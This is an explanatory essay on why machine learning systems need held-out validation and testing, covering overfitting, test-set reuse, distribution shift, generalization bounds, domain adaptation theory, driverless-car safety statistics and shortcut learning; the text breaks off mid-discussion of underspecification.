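# Why AI systems need validation and testing before they can be relied on with new inputs

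## What training, validation and testing each show

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is made this way, including spam filters, programs that read X-rays, and the language models behind chatbots. Developers can easily measure how well a system does on the examples they fitted it to. But they build it for inputs that nobody has seen yet, such as tomorrow's email or the next patient's scan, and a system that does well on the old examples may do badly on the new ones. Researchers say a system generalizes when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, and they test it to find out whether it does.

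As a practical rule, people should therefore not rely on a system with new inputs until someone has tested it on inputs of that kind. How much this requires depends on what training, validation and test scores can each show, which depends on how developers obtain them.

### Fitting and memorizing

To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails and label each one as spam or not spam. These labeled emails are the training data, the examples used to adjust the filter. The filter is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in an email and outputs a prediction. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The procedure repeats this with one batch of emails after another, usually going through the whole collection many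 times.

Training reduces the average loss over the training examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this average is a stand-in for the average loss over every email the system could ever receive. Developers would like to reduce that second average directly, but they do not have all those emails, so they work with the ones they have and hope that the two averages are close.

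A program can get every training example right and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Suppose a program only stores 1,000 labelled emails, half of them spam. If an incoming email exactly matches a stored one, the program gives the stored label. Otherwise, it tosses a coin. It gets all 1,000 stored emails right, but only about 500 of 1,000 new ones, again half spam. A second program, a filter that has learned some real patterns in spam, gets 930 of the stored emails right and 920 of the new ones. Anyone who chose between the two by their training scores would pick the memorizer, because it scores 100% and the filter scores 93%.

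The memorizer is an extreme case of overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold in the available examples but not in new ones. Milder cases are more common. For example, if every email in the collection that mentions Tuesday happens to be spam, a filter may learn to treat the word as a sign of spam.

Ordinary neural networks, the kind of system behind most current AI, can memorize their training examples much as a lookup table does. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so there was no real pattern linking pictures to labels. An image-recognition network called Inception, trained on these labels, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but 9.78% on the test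 pictures, where pure guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored between about 86% and 89% in testing, depending on which standard training aids the researchers used. The training scores were therefore identical, while accuracy on new pictures differed by more than 75 percentage points.

The researchers also randomized only some of the labels. Training accuracy stayed perfect, while test error rose steadily towards the level of guessing as the share of random labels grew. The networks learned whatever real pattern remained and memorized the rest, but training accuracy didn't show how much they had memorized.

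### Why developers split the examples three ways

To check how a system handles new inputs, developers keep some examples out of training and score the system on those. One held-back set is enough if they train only one system, but in practice they train many versions with different designs and settings and keep the best. Choosing the version that scores best on the held-back examples partly fits the system to them, so developers need a separate set to test the version they choose.

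Suppose, for example, that a developer makes 100 copies of the memorizer, each with its own coin, and scores them all on the same 1,000 held-back emails. On average they get 500 right, but the luckiest copy will probably get around 540. If the developer picks that copy and reports 54% accuracy, the extra 4 percentage points are luck, and the copy will get about 50% right on the next 1,000 emails.

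Developers split their examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters. They keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between versions of the model. They use the test set for neither purpose, and keep it for a final estimate of how well the chosen version performs. When examples are scarce, developers often replace the validation set with cross-validation: they cut the training data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part left out each time, and average the scores on the parts left out. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of a widely used programming library, advises keeping a separate test set even then.

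Test results are misleading if the same examples appear in both the training set and the test set. Google's *Datasets*, part of a free machine learning course, describes a spam filter that reaches 99% precision on both sets. The developers had forgotten to remove duplicate spam emails before splitting the data. In the invented example, if 300 of the 1,000 test emails are copies of stored ones, the memorizer gets those 300 right plus about half of the other 700, so its score rises from 50% to 65% even though its ability hasn't improved. With language models, this problem is called contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers are in the training data.

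A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers see the test score, change the system in response, and test again on the same examples, they are using those examples to choose between versions, so the test set has become a validation set. In the worst case, someone can work out every label from the scores alone. Suppose they can submit answers to the 1,000 test emails and see only the total score. They change one answer at a time and resubmit. If the score goes up, the new answer is right; if it goes down, the old one was. After about a thousand submissions, they can present a program that scores 100% on the test and 50% on anything else. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* includes a version of this problem as an exercise. The chapter advises people who run a series of public contests to keep several test sets, use a new one for each round, and treat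 the used one as validation data from then on.

Developers can overfit to a held-back test set without cheating. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how this ordinarily happens in machine learning competitions, where teams adjust their entries after seeing their scores on a public leaderboard, and the scores keep improving while true performance does not. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues did the mathematical work behind that article in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They warned that reusing a held-back set in this way can easily lead to overfitting, and gave an algorithm that lets analysts check many successive versions against one set while provably avoiding it.

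Reusing a held-back set seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Competitors had repeatedly checked their progress against one held-back set, and the organizers had used a separate set only once, to decide the final ranking. The researchers compared the rankings from the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

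In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the 2015 algorithm and the Kaggle study, distinguishes between ranking systems and measuring their accuracy. Researchers have reported results on CIFAR-10 in more than 15,000 papers, which breaks the rules against reusing test sets. Yet it ranks the popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The accuracies do not carry over from one collection to another, even when the collections are similar. A heavily reused test can therefore still be good evidence that one system beats another, but it is a poorer guide to how often a system will be wrong, which is what someone who wants to rely on it usually needs to know.

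### When the inputs change

So far the new emails have been of the same kind as the old ones. Statisticians would say that they come from the same distribution, meaning the pattern of how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution. The standard theory assumes that training data, test data and future inputs all come, independently of one another, from a single distribution. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, without that assumption or some weaker substitute, a result on one set of data implies nothing about another.

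A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data that developers used to train or test a system and that of the inputs it receives in use. Dive into Deep Learning describes three common kinds.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a program might train on photographs of cats and dogs and then be given cartoons. The right answer for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the cartoon looks different from the photographs in the training data.

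Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, the share of patients with a disease can rise and fall while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a program flags flu among people with a cough, catching 90% of those who have it and wrongly flagging 5% of those who do not. In January, 1,000 of the 2,000 people with coughs have flu. The program flags 900 of them and 50 others, so about 95% of its flags are right. In July, only 100 of 2,000 have flu. The program flags 90 of them and 95 others, so more than half its flags are wrong. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5% to nearly 95%, because most of July's patients do not have flu and the program correctly clears most of them, so a doctor who tracked only accuracy would miss the change.

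Concept shift occurs when the same input comes to require a different answer. In some parts of the United States, for example, "coke" means any fizzy drink, so a program that handles an order for a "coke" correctly in one city could misinterpret the same order in another.

No training method can guard against every possible shift. In the textbook's extreme case, the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap, so every cat now counts as a dog. Developers could not detect this change from the pictures alone. They have to assume something about how the future will resemble the past, and they can check that assumption only with evidence from the new setting.

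Sometimes deploying a system causes the shift. Spammers study which messages get through and write new ones unlike any the filter has processed. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose program finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants who wear sneakers default. Once the lender uses this to make decisions, applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, although they are no more creditworthy than before.

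### What the system is for

Whether a shift matters depends on what people want to use the system for. A system's intended scope is the set of tasks, users and conditions that its developers both intend it for and have tested it with. If a company intends its filter for all email but has tested it only on English-language office mail, it has evidence only for that kind of mail. Makers of driverless cars call the intended scope the operational design domain.

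Verification checks that developers built a system as specified, while validation checks that the finished system is fit for its use. This sense of "validation" is broader than the one in "validation set", and the overlap causes much confusion. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an international standard that defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The guidance also recommends that accuracy figures be paired with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

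A system can pass verification and fail validation. Dive into Deep Learning describes a real startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. The book explains that a program could easily tell the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. If the specification had been "separate the sick from the healthy samples in this collection", the program would have met it. But the program was meant to find the disease among older men, and for that purpose the score was close to worthless. Holding back a random fifth of the samples as a test set would not have exposed the problem, since the healthy samples in that fifth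 would also have come from students.

Validation also needs knowledge that the developer may lack. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing says that a model's developer often doesn't know how customers will use it, and that customers know the use but lack the developer's technical insight. It adds that results hold only for a time, because the surroundings change and so do some systems.

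### The claim in three parts

The rule about not relying on untested systems contains three separate claims, and they do not all rest on the same evidence.

A training score is weak evidence about new inputs. Dive into Deep Learning explains in its chapter on generalization that when a system is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, a low training error does not guarantee a low error on new data, but it does not imply a high one either. Elsewhere the textbook says, less carefully, that high training accuracy "means nothing". If a system is too simple to memorize its examples, success on them shows that it has found some real pattern. Large neural networks can memorize their examples, as the random labels showed.

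A test score supports claims only about inputs like those in the test. For those inputs, it can be very good evidence, and statistics can give it a margin of error. It is harder to establish that the test inputs are like those the system will receive in use. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets makes the test examples resemble the training examples, but doesn't ensure that they resemble the inputs in use.

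Using an AI system beyond its tested scope requires new evidence. This claim is the most open to dispute, because success on many different tasks might seem to justify some trust in the system on the next one.

Training, validation and testing results do not imply that a system will fail on new inputs. In StatLect's *Domain shift*, Marco Taboga fitted a program to predict inflation from 270 observations and measured its accuracy by R squared, where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. When he shuffled the observations and tested on random fifths, R squared averaged 0.60. When he held out whole stretches of time instead, the average fell to 0.38. The fall came entirely from the earliest of the five stretches, where the program scored −0.67, probably because the economy had behaved differently then. On the other four it scored between 0.55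 and 0.68, about as well as before. The 0.60 average did not indicate that the program would do badly on any stretch, or which one.

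## What mathematics guarantees about new inputs

A spam filter that gets 920 of 1,000 test emails right has a measured accuracy of 92%, but another 1,000 emails of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The filter's true accuracy is the share it would get right of all the emails of that kind it could ever receive. Nobody can measure that directly, but probability theory gives a limit on how far it is likely to be from the measured figure.

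### A margin of error for a finished model

The usual limit comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose developers finish a model and then draw n test cases, independently of one another, from the distribution that the model will meet in use. For any margin ε, the chance that the measured accuracy misses the true accuracy by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²).

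For 95% confidence, setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 ÷ (2n)). With 1,000 test cases, ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence range for the filter's true accuracy is 87.7% to 96.3%. The 95% means that if many teams each tested a finished model this way, at least 95% of them would get a range that contains their model's true accuracy.

The formula does not depend on the model, so the margin is the same for a filter with ten parameters and a network with a trillion. Once the model is fixed, each test case is like a coin toss that comes up "right" with some fixed probability. The average of many independent tosses tends to be close to that probability, and more tosses tend to bring it closer. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 18,400. The formula is cautious because it has to hold for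 every possible accuracy. For a filter near 92% accuracy, the usual statistical approximation gives a smaller margin of about 1.7 points.

These guarantees require test cases drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs. A thousand emails from ten long conversations are not independent, and emails from one office do not come from the distribution of all email. Methods that attach an error guarantee to each prediction have a similar limit, because they assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

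### Why the formula fails for training scores

If the developer of the memorizing program put its perfect score on the 1,000 stored emails into Hoeffding's formula, the formula would give a true accuracy of at least 95.7%, but the real figure is 50%. The formula fails because the developer built the program from the answers to those same emails. The program would have scored 100% on them whatever their labels were, so its successes are not like tosses of a coin with a fixed probability of heads.

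One fix is to use a margin that holds for every model the developer might have chosen. If there are K possible models, the chance that at least one has a score off by more than the margin ε is at most K times the bound for a single model, or 2K × exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 4.3 percentage points for one model to 6.4 for 100 models and 9.4 for a million. If a developer scores a million copies of the memorizer on 1,000 held-back emails, the luckiest will probably get about 575 right. The ordinary margin gives a range of 53.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the true accuracy of 50%, but the wider margin's range includes it.

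The margin of error grows slowly with the number of models, but training chooses among an enormous number of them. A fairly small network has a million parameters, and if a computer stores each one in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is about 1,500 percentage points. Accuracy can only vary by 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any level of accuracy on new inputs.

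The best-known of the more refined measures of the size of a class of models is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, however they are labelled, some model in the class classifies them all correctly. Straight lines that separate points on a sheet of paper can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard bound based on the VC dimension. For straight lines and 1,000 training examples, the bound on how far the true error can exceed the training error is about 33 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, it falls to about 4 points. Even for this simple class, a similar guarantee takes roughly a hundred times as many examples when it is based on a training score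 rather than a test score.

The bound is much looser for neural networks. A network that can fit any labels on its training pictures has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of pictures, and the bound then allows a gap of more than 100 points. The image network that Zhang and colleagues tested fit random labels perfectly, yet the same network did well on new pictures after training on the true labels. A related measure, Rademacher complexity, usually gives tighter bounds because it uses the average fit to random labels instead of the worst case, but it does not help with a network that fits random labels perfectly. The bounds were correct but too loose to distinguish the network trained on true labels from one that had learned nothing.

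### No free lunch

So far, this section has assumed that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. In his no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, David Wolpert compared learning methods by their average accuracy on inputs outside the training set, giving equal weight to every possible way of labeling those inputs. On that average, all methods tie and none beats guessing, which at first seems to rule out learning.

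Three unseen emails, for example, have eight possible combinations of "spam" and "not spam". If all eight are equally likely whatever the earlier emails were like, any three predictions will be right 1.5 times on average, so a filter trained on a million emails will do no better than random guessing.

The standard reply is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible problems. Almost every labeling in Wolpert's average is noise. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish about a million different emails, so a full list of the right answers takes about a million bits. Fewer than one labeling in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than that list. Real spammers, however, reuse phrases and links, so similar emails tend to deserve the same label, and a method that looks for simple patterns does much better than guessing. This reply is right, but it relies on a fact about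 email that mathematics alone cannot establish, so developers need evidence that the same regularity holds for any new kind of input.

Excluding the absurd labelings does not guarantee that a learner will find the right rule. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that knows the right rule is on a short list, perhaps of only three rules. It proves that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, someone can choose the training inputs so that no learning method is sure to recover the right rule, however large the training set is.

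The proof considers three rules that each give every input one of two labels, so at least two of the rules must agree on each input. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all the training examples come from those inputs, the data can't show which of the two rules produced the labels. For example, one rule might flag every email that mentions a lottery, and another might also flag every email in Portuguese. A million emails in English would fit both rules equally well, because the rules differ only on Portuguese emails that don't mention a lottery. One such email, correctly labeled, would show which rule produced the labels.

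Yang and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the learner doesn't have to recover the rule exactly and may make a small share of errors. They also show that learning succeeds if the list of rules is finite and every input has some chance of appearing in training. Enough examples then make the error as small as anyone likes, even if the inputs common in use were rare in training.

Knowing the structure of a problem can help even more. Yang and colleagues cite a result about rules that a very simple machine can compute by moving between a fixed number of internal states as it reads a string of symbols. If ten states are enough, the right answers for all strings of up to 18 symbols determine the right answers for strings of every length. This guarantee covers unseen inputs, but only for that kind of rule and only for longer strings, so it does not extend to harder theorems, for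 example.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

In practice, developers usually know something about how a new setting relates to the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a low error in one setting guarantees about another. They call the setting that supplied the labeled examples the source, and the setting where people will use the system the target. For any model in a given class, their bound is

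target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

When developers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound has one more term, an allowance for chance that shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error is how often the model is wrong in the old setting, and an ordinary test set estimates it.

The divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are for this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of models. Measuring it requires no labels, because the models are compared only with each other. Developers can approximate it by training a program to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the program can barely tell them apart, the divergence is small.

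The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. It is large when no model in the class works well in both settings. The change from photographs to cartoons mainly raises the divergence, while the change in what "coke" means raises λ.

The proof compares the model with the best joint model. Whenever the model is wrong in the target setting, either the best joint model is also wrong or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is higher in the target setting than in the source setting by at most half the divergence. In the source setting, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

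If a filter has a source error of 8%, half the divergence is 5 points and λ is 3 points, the filter will be wrong on at most 16% of the new emails. If λ is 40 points instead, the bound is 53%, which is useless. The filter must then be wrong on at least 32% of the new emails, because it is wrong on 8% of the old ones and no model in the class has errors in the two settings that sum to less than 40%.

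λ depends on the right answers in the new setting, so nobody can estimate it without labeled examples from there. Redko and colleagues tabulate about two dozen bounds or groups of bounds on error in a new setting, and most contain a term that, like λ, cannot be estimated from the available data.

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, use heart disease as their running example. A program learns from patients at a hospital in Budapest to predict the disease from age and cholesterol, and then has to predict it for patients in Long Beach, California. Patient records show that the two groups differ in age. But to tell whether a 60-year-old in Long Beach has the same risk as a 60-year-old in Budapest with the same cholesterol, someone also needs to know which Long Beach patients had the disease.

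*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift, where the right answers stay the same, is not enough to guarantee accuracy on new inputs. The paper places the source inputs at odd-numbered points along a line and the target inputs at the even-numbered points between them.

Suppose a program has to predict which houses on a street will flood, and it has records only for the odd-numbered side, where no house ever has. The odd and even numbers cover the same range, so a program that works by dividing the street at some house number can barely distinguish the two sides. No house is on both sides, so the records cannot contradict the assumption that each house's correct answer stays the same. But the even side might be next to the river. Consider two possible streets with these same records, one where every even-numbered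 house floods and one where none does. The program makes the same predictions for both, so its error rates on the even-numbered houses of the two streets add up to 100%. On at least one of the streets, it gets at least half of those houses wrong.

For any learning method without labels from the target, and for any sample size, the theorem gives a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time. This can happen under covariate shift even when the divergence is tiny, and also when λ is tiny but the divergence is large. If both are small, the 2010 bound applies and learning works, but we can only assume that λ is small until someone collects labels from the target.

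### Inputs the training data never covered

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general version of this argument that applies to any kind of input missing from training. Suppose some inputs never occur in the training setting but do occur where the system is used. Two labeling rules can agree on everything else and give opposite answers on those inputs. Both rules produce identical training data, so no method that learns only from that data can guarantee a low error under both.

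Zhao's result assumes that nothing connects the labels of the missing inputs to the labels of the others. When developers can justify such a connection, they may be able to use it to infer the missing labels. For instance, a collection of bird photographs might include land birds on land and on water, but water birds only on water. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) covers such cases, where one combination of label and background is missing from the source data. Its method uses unlabeled target data to estimate how common each combination is, and has a bound on the target error under its assumptions. If the new photographs show birds against the sky, a background absent from the source data, the problem becomes much harder and the method does not cover it.

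Zhao describes another option: methods that receive labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and must either produce a model with low error or reject the target data as too different. A hospital whose data is rejected still has no working program, but it hasn't been given an unjustified guarantee.

In the worst case, a few labeled examples from the new setting do not reduce the amount of source data needed for training. *Rural Readiness* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning across settings that an adversary chooses, proves that they reduce it only once there are enough of them to learn from directly. That takes on the order of d ÷ ε² examples, where d measures the complexity of the class of models and ε is the error the developer will tolerate. Testing needs far fewer examples, because the number given by Hoeffding's formula does not depend on d. With an ε of 5 percentage points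 and a d of 1,000, learning could take something like 400,000 labeled examples, while checking a finished model to within 5 points takes about 740.

How much a new kind of input matters also depends on how common it is. Suppose a system gets 99% of familiar inputs right but only 50% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 10% of use. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%.

If developers test the system on 1,000 familiar inputs, they will measure about 99% accuracy, and Hoeffding's margin will put the true accuracy at 94.7% or more. Accuracy in actual use is 94.1%, which is below that range, because the margin is valid only for familiar inputs and the test included no unfamiliar ones. About 85% of the system's errors fall on the unfamiliar tenth of its inputs. If those inputs all come from one group of patients, the program is useless to that group, and the average over all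 patients hides this.

The same sum can also be reassuring. If developers know that the new kind of input makes up at most 1% of use, a system that gets every such input wrong is still right about 98% of the time overall. They can measure that share without labels if they can recognize the new kind. To find out how the system does on those inputs, however, they need to collect them deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten, and the margin for ten cases is 43 percentage points.

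### Failures too rare to observe

For many systems, the rate of disastrous failures matters most, but a test may well contain none. Statisticians then use the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of n trials in a row without a failure, which is (1 − p) to the power n if the failure rate is p. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is even lower when p is higher. So 1,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's margin, but it still allows nearly 3,000 failures a day in a system used a million times daily.

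Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Robotaxi companies have since driven far more.

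Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. In 275 million miles it would cause 1.5 deaths on average, so it would have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none. After one death, the company would need a total of about 435 million miles to make the same claim.

Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths, to measure a rate like the human one to within 20%. This would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on those. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety from fatal crashes before the cars go on sale, and that the task gets harder as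 the cars get better.

Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues replied in 2019 that this calculation treats the car as a complete unknown on its first day of road testing. Engineers may already have good reasons to expect it to be safe, based on its design and earlier checks. Bayesian statistics can combine such expectations with road miles. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. An optimistic starting point can produce an optimistic answer, so Zhao, Strigini and colleagues ask the assessor for only a limited judgment, such as a 90% probability that the car meets its design target, and fill in the rest in the most pessimistic way consistent with that judgment.

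In a simplified version, suppose the design target is a tenth of the human death rate and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. In the worst case, the car either only just meets the target or is very slightly worse than a human driver. About 76 million miles without a death would then raise the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver to 95%. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, reaching 95% takes about 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock calculated.

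The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior evidence, so most of the argument is now about whether the 90% is justified. If the 90% came mainly from simulation, it depends on whether the simulated streets resemble real ones. An assessor who overlooked a hazard will be too confident about the kind of situation that the simulator also left out. The reply does show that a company needs 275 million miles only if it has no other evidence that it can defend.

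Both calculations also require that driving conditions in the test resemble those in use and that the car stays the same. A hundred million miles in sunny suburbs provide little evidence of how the car will perform in snow, and after a major software update it is debatable how many of the old miles still count.

### What worst-case theory leaves open

Each impossibility proof constructs a bad case. The program fails on one of the two imaginary streets, but the proof does not show which one a real street resembles. Kouw and Loog similarly note that any method of adapting to a new setting without labels will fail in some setting. Such a method could still work in every hospital that buys it. The theorems do not estimate how common the bad cases are, because that depends on the hospitals, roads and spammers the program encounters.

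The lack of a guarantee does not mean a system will fail. The bounds for large neural networks were empty even while the networks classified most new photographs correctly. Nor does a system's success in several new settings refute the theorems. It gives some evidence that those settings share a regularity with the training data, and perhaps that similar settings will too. Experiments are needed to determine how far that evidence extends.

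In a single setting, testing the program on a modest number of labeled cases can replace most of this theory. If the hospital in Long Beach runs the finished Budapest program on 200 randomly chosen patients and then finds out which of them have heart disease, it can use Hoeffding's formula to estimate the program's accuracy there to within about 10 percentage points. The hospital does not need to know λ, the divergence or anything about how the program was trained.

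## Experiments on why a high test score can mislead

The impossibility proofs need only two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. Experiments with trained networks show that many such rules can also fit real training data, and that a network sometimes learns one its developers did not want.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position instead of their shape.

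At least three rules fit those training pictures. They sort by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also do well on held-back pictures with the same layout, so telling them apart requires pictures on which they give different answers. Moving the shapes exposes the position rule but not the pixel-counting rule, which fails only when the sizes change. A test like this can therefore rule out only the shortcuts that its designers thought of or happened to include.

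A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues reach this idea by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training data, and some that do are overfitted and fail on held-back examples. Of the rules that pass both checks, some rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in this dataset. Those rules fail when the feature no longer accompanies the answer, while the intended rule keeps working. Because rules that rely on shortcuts pass an ordinary test set, detecting them requires data from a different distribution.

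A network can learn a shortcut only if its training data allow one. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognize a cow on a beach. X-ray programs have similarly learned to recognize the hospital. The shortcuts a network uses also depend on its design. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture and will label a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat is given an elephant's skin. But a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in a picture, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons.

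Animals can also pass a test in a way its designers didn't intend. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in color. That had been surprising because rats have poor color vision.

More recent systems also pick up cues that have little to do with the task. Chi and colleagues found in 2025 that vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, answered questions about diagrams better than chance after the researchers removed the diagrams. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for these models, reviews this case among several.

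### What makes a network learn the shortcut

To find out what causes a network to learn a shortcut, researchers need to control how strongly training favors it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, did this with a simple puzzle. The network is given three symbols, the third of which repeats either the first or the second, and then two new symbols with which it has to continue the pattern. The researchers used arbitrary symbols, but in words, "apple hammer apple, pear saw" should continue with "pear", and "apple hammer hammer, pear saw" with "saw".

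In the unbiased version, any symbol can appear in either position, so the network has to compare the symbols. In the biased version, the researchers reserved some symbols for the first position and others for the second, as if fruit always came first and tools second. The network can then skip the comparison and repeat the first new word if the third word is a fruit, or the second new word if it is a tool. To detect this shortcut, the researchers swapped the two groups in a separate test. After "hammer apple hammer, saw pear", the right answer is "saw", but the shortcut gives "pear".

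Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch, most of them built like GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The networks had almost perfect accuracy on new puzzles with the same bias as the training data, at every level of bias. Networks trained with a vocabulary of only 100 symbols did well on the swapped puzzles if the training data had no bias, but failed if every symbol had a reserved position. Networks trained with a much larger vocabulary solved the swapped puzzles at every level of bias.

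The researchers also tested the networks' internal workings by replacing the average internal activity for one pattern with the average for the other and recording how often the answer changed to match. The answer should change if a network represents the pattern separately from the symbols. It did in 98% of trials for networks trained without bias, and in almost none for networks trained with full bias. A small vocabulary had a similar effect even without bias. With 50 symbols, the substitution never changed the answer at the point where the network first reached 95% accuracy, but it nearly always did with 500 symbols or more.

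The networks trained on 50 symbols eventually learned the pattern, but this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95% accuracy. A developer who saved one copy early and another late would have two networks with similar test scores that worked in different ways. A smaller network, with about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, took longer to reach high accuracy but used the pattern as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

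Li and Webb varied the training data, kept the network the same, and saw the learned method change, which is good evidence that the training data affects which method a network learns. Their experiment does not show how often the problem occurs in use, because they chose the levels of bias themselves, and real training data rarely restricts every word to one position before the system is used on inputs with the positions swapped. They also say it is unclear how the same process unfolds in large models trained for a long time on mixed data.

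Experiments on more realistic material have the same strength and limit. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests programs that learn to recognize a class of sounds from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background noise stopped matching the class, and fell again when the designers chose backgrounds that suggested the wrong class as often as possible. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers gave two vision-language models extra training on pictures with misleading cues. As the researchers included more kinds of cue, the models did better on kinds that were not in the training but worse on ordinary pictures. One explanation is that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

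### Models that score alike and behave differently

If several rules fit the data equally well, chance may determine which one a network learns. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and developers rarely think about it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same score on held-back data. They first illustrate the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/*D*, where *D* is the number of days people stay infectious. If the data show growth of 0.2 a day, a transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits exactly, and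 so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. The two versions look the same at first, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and less than 5% in the second.

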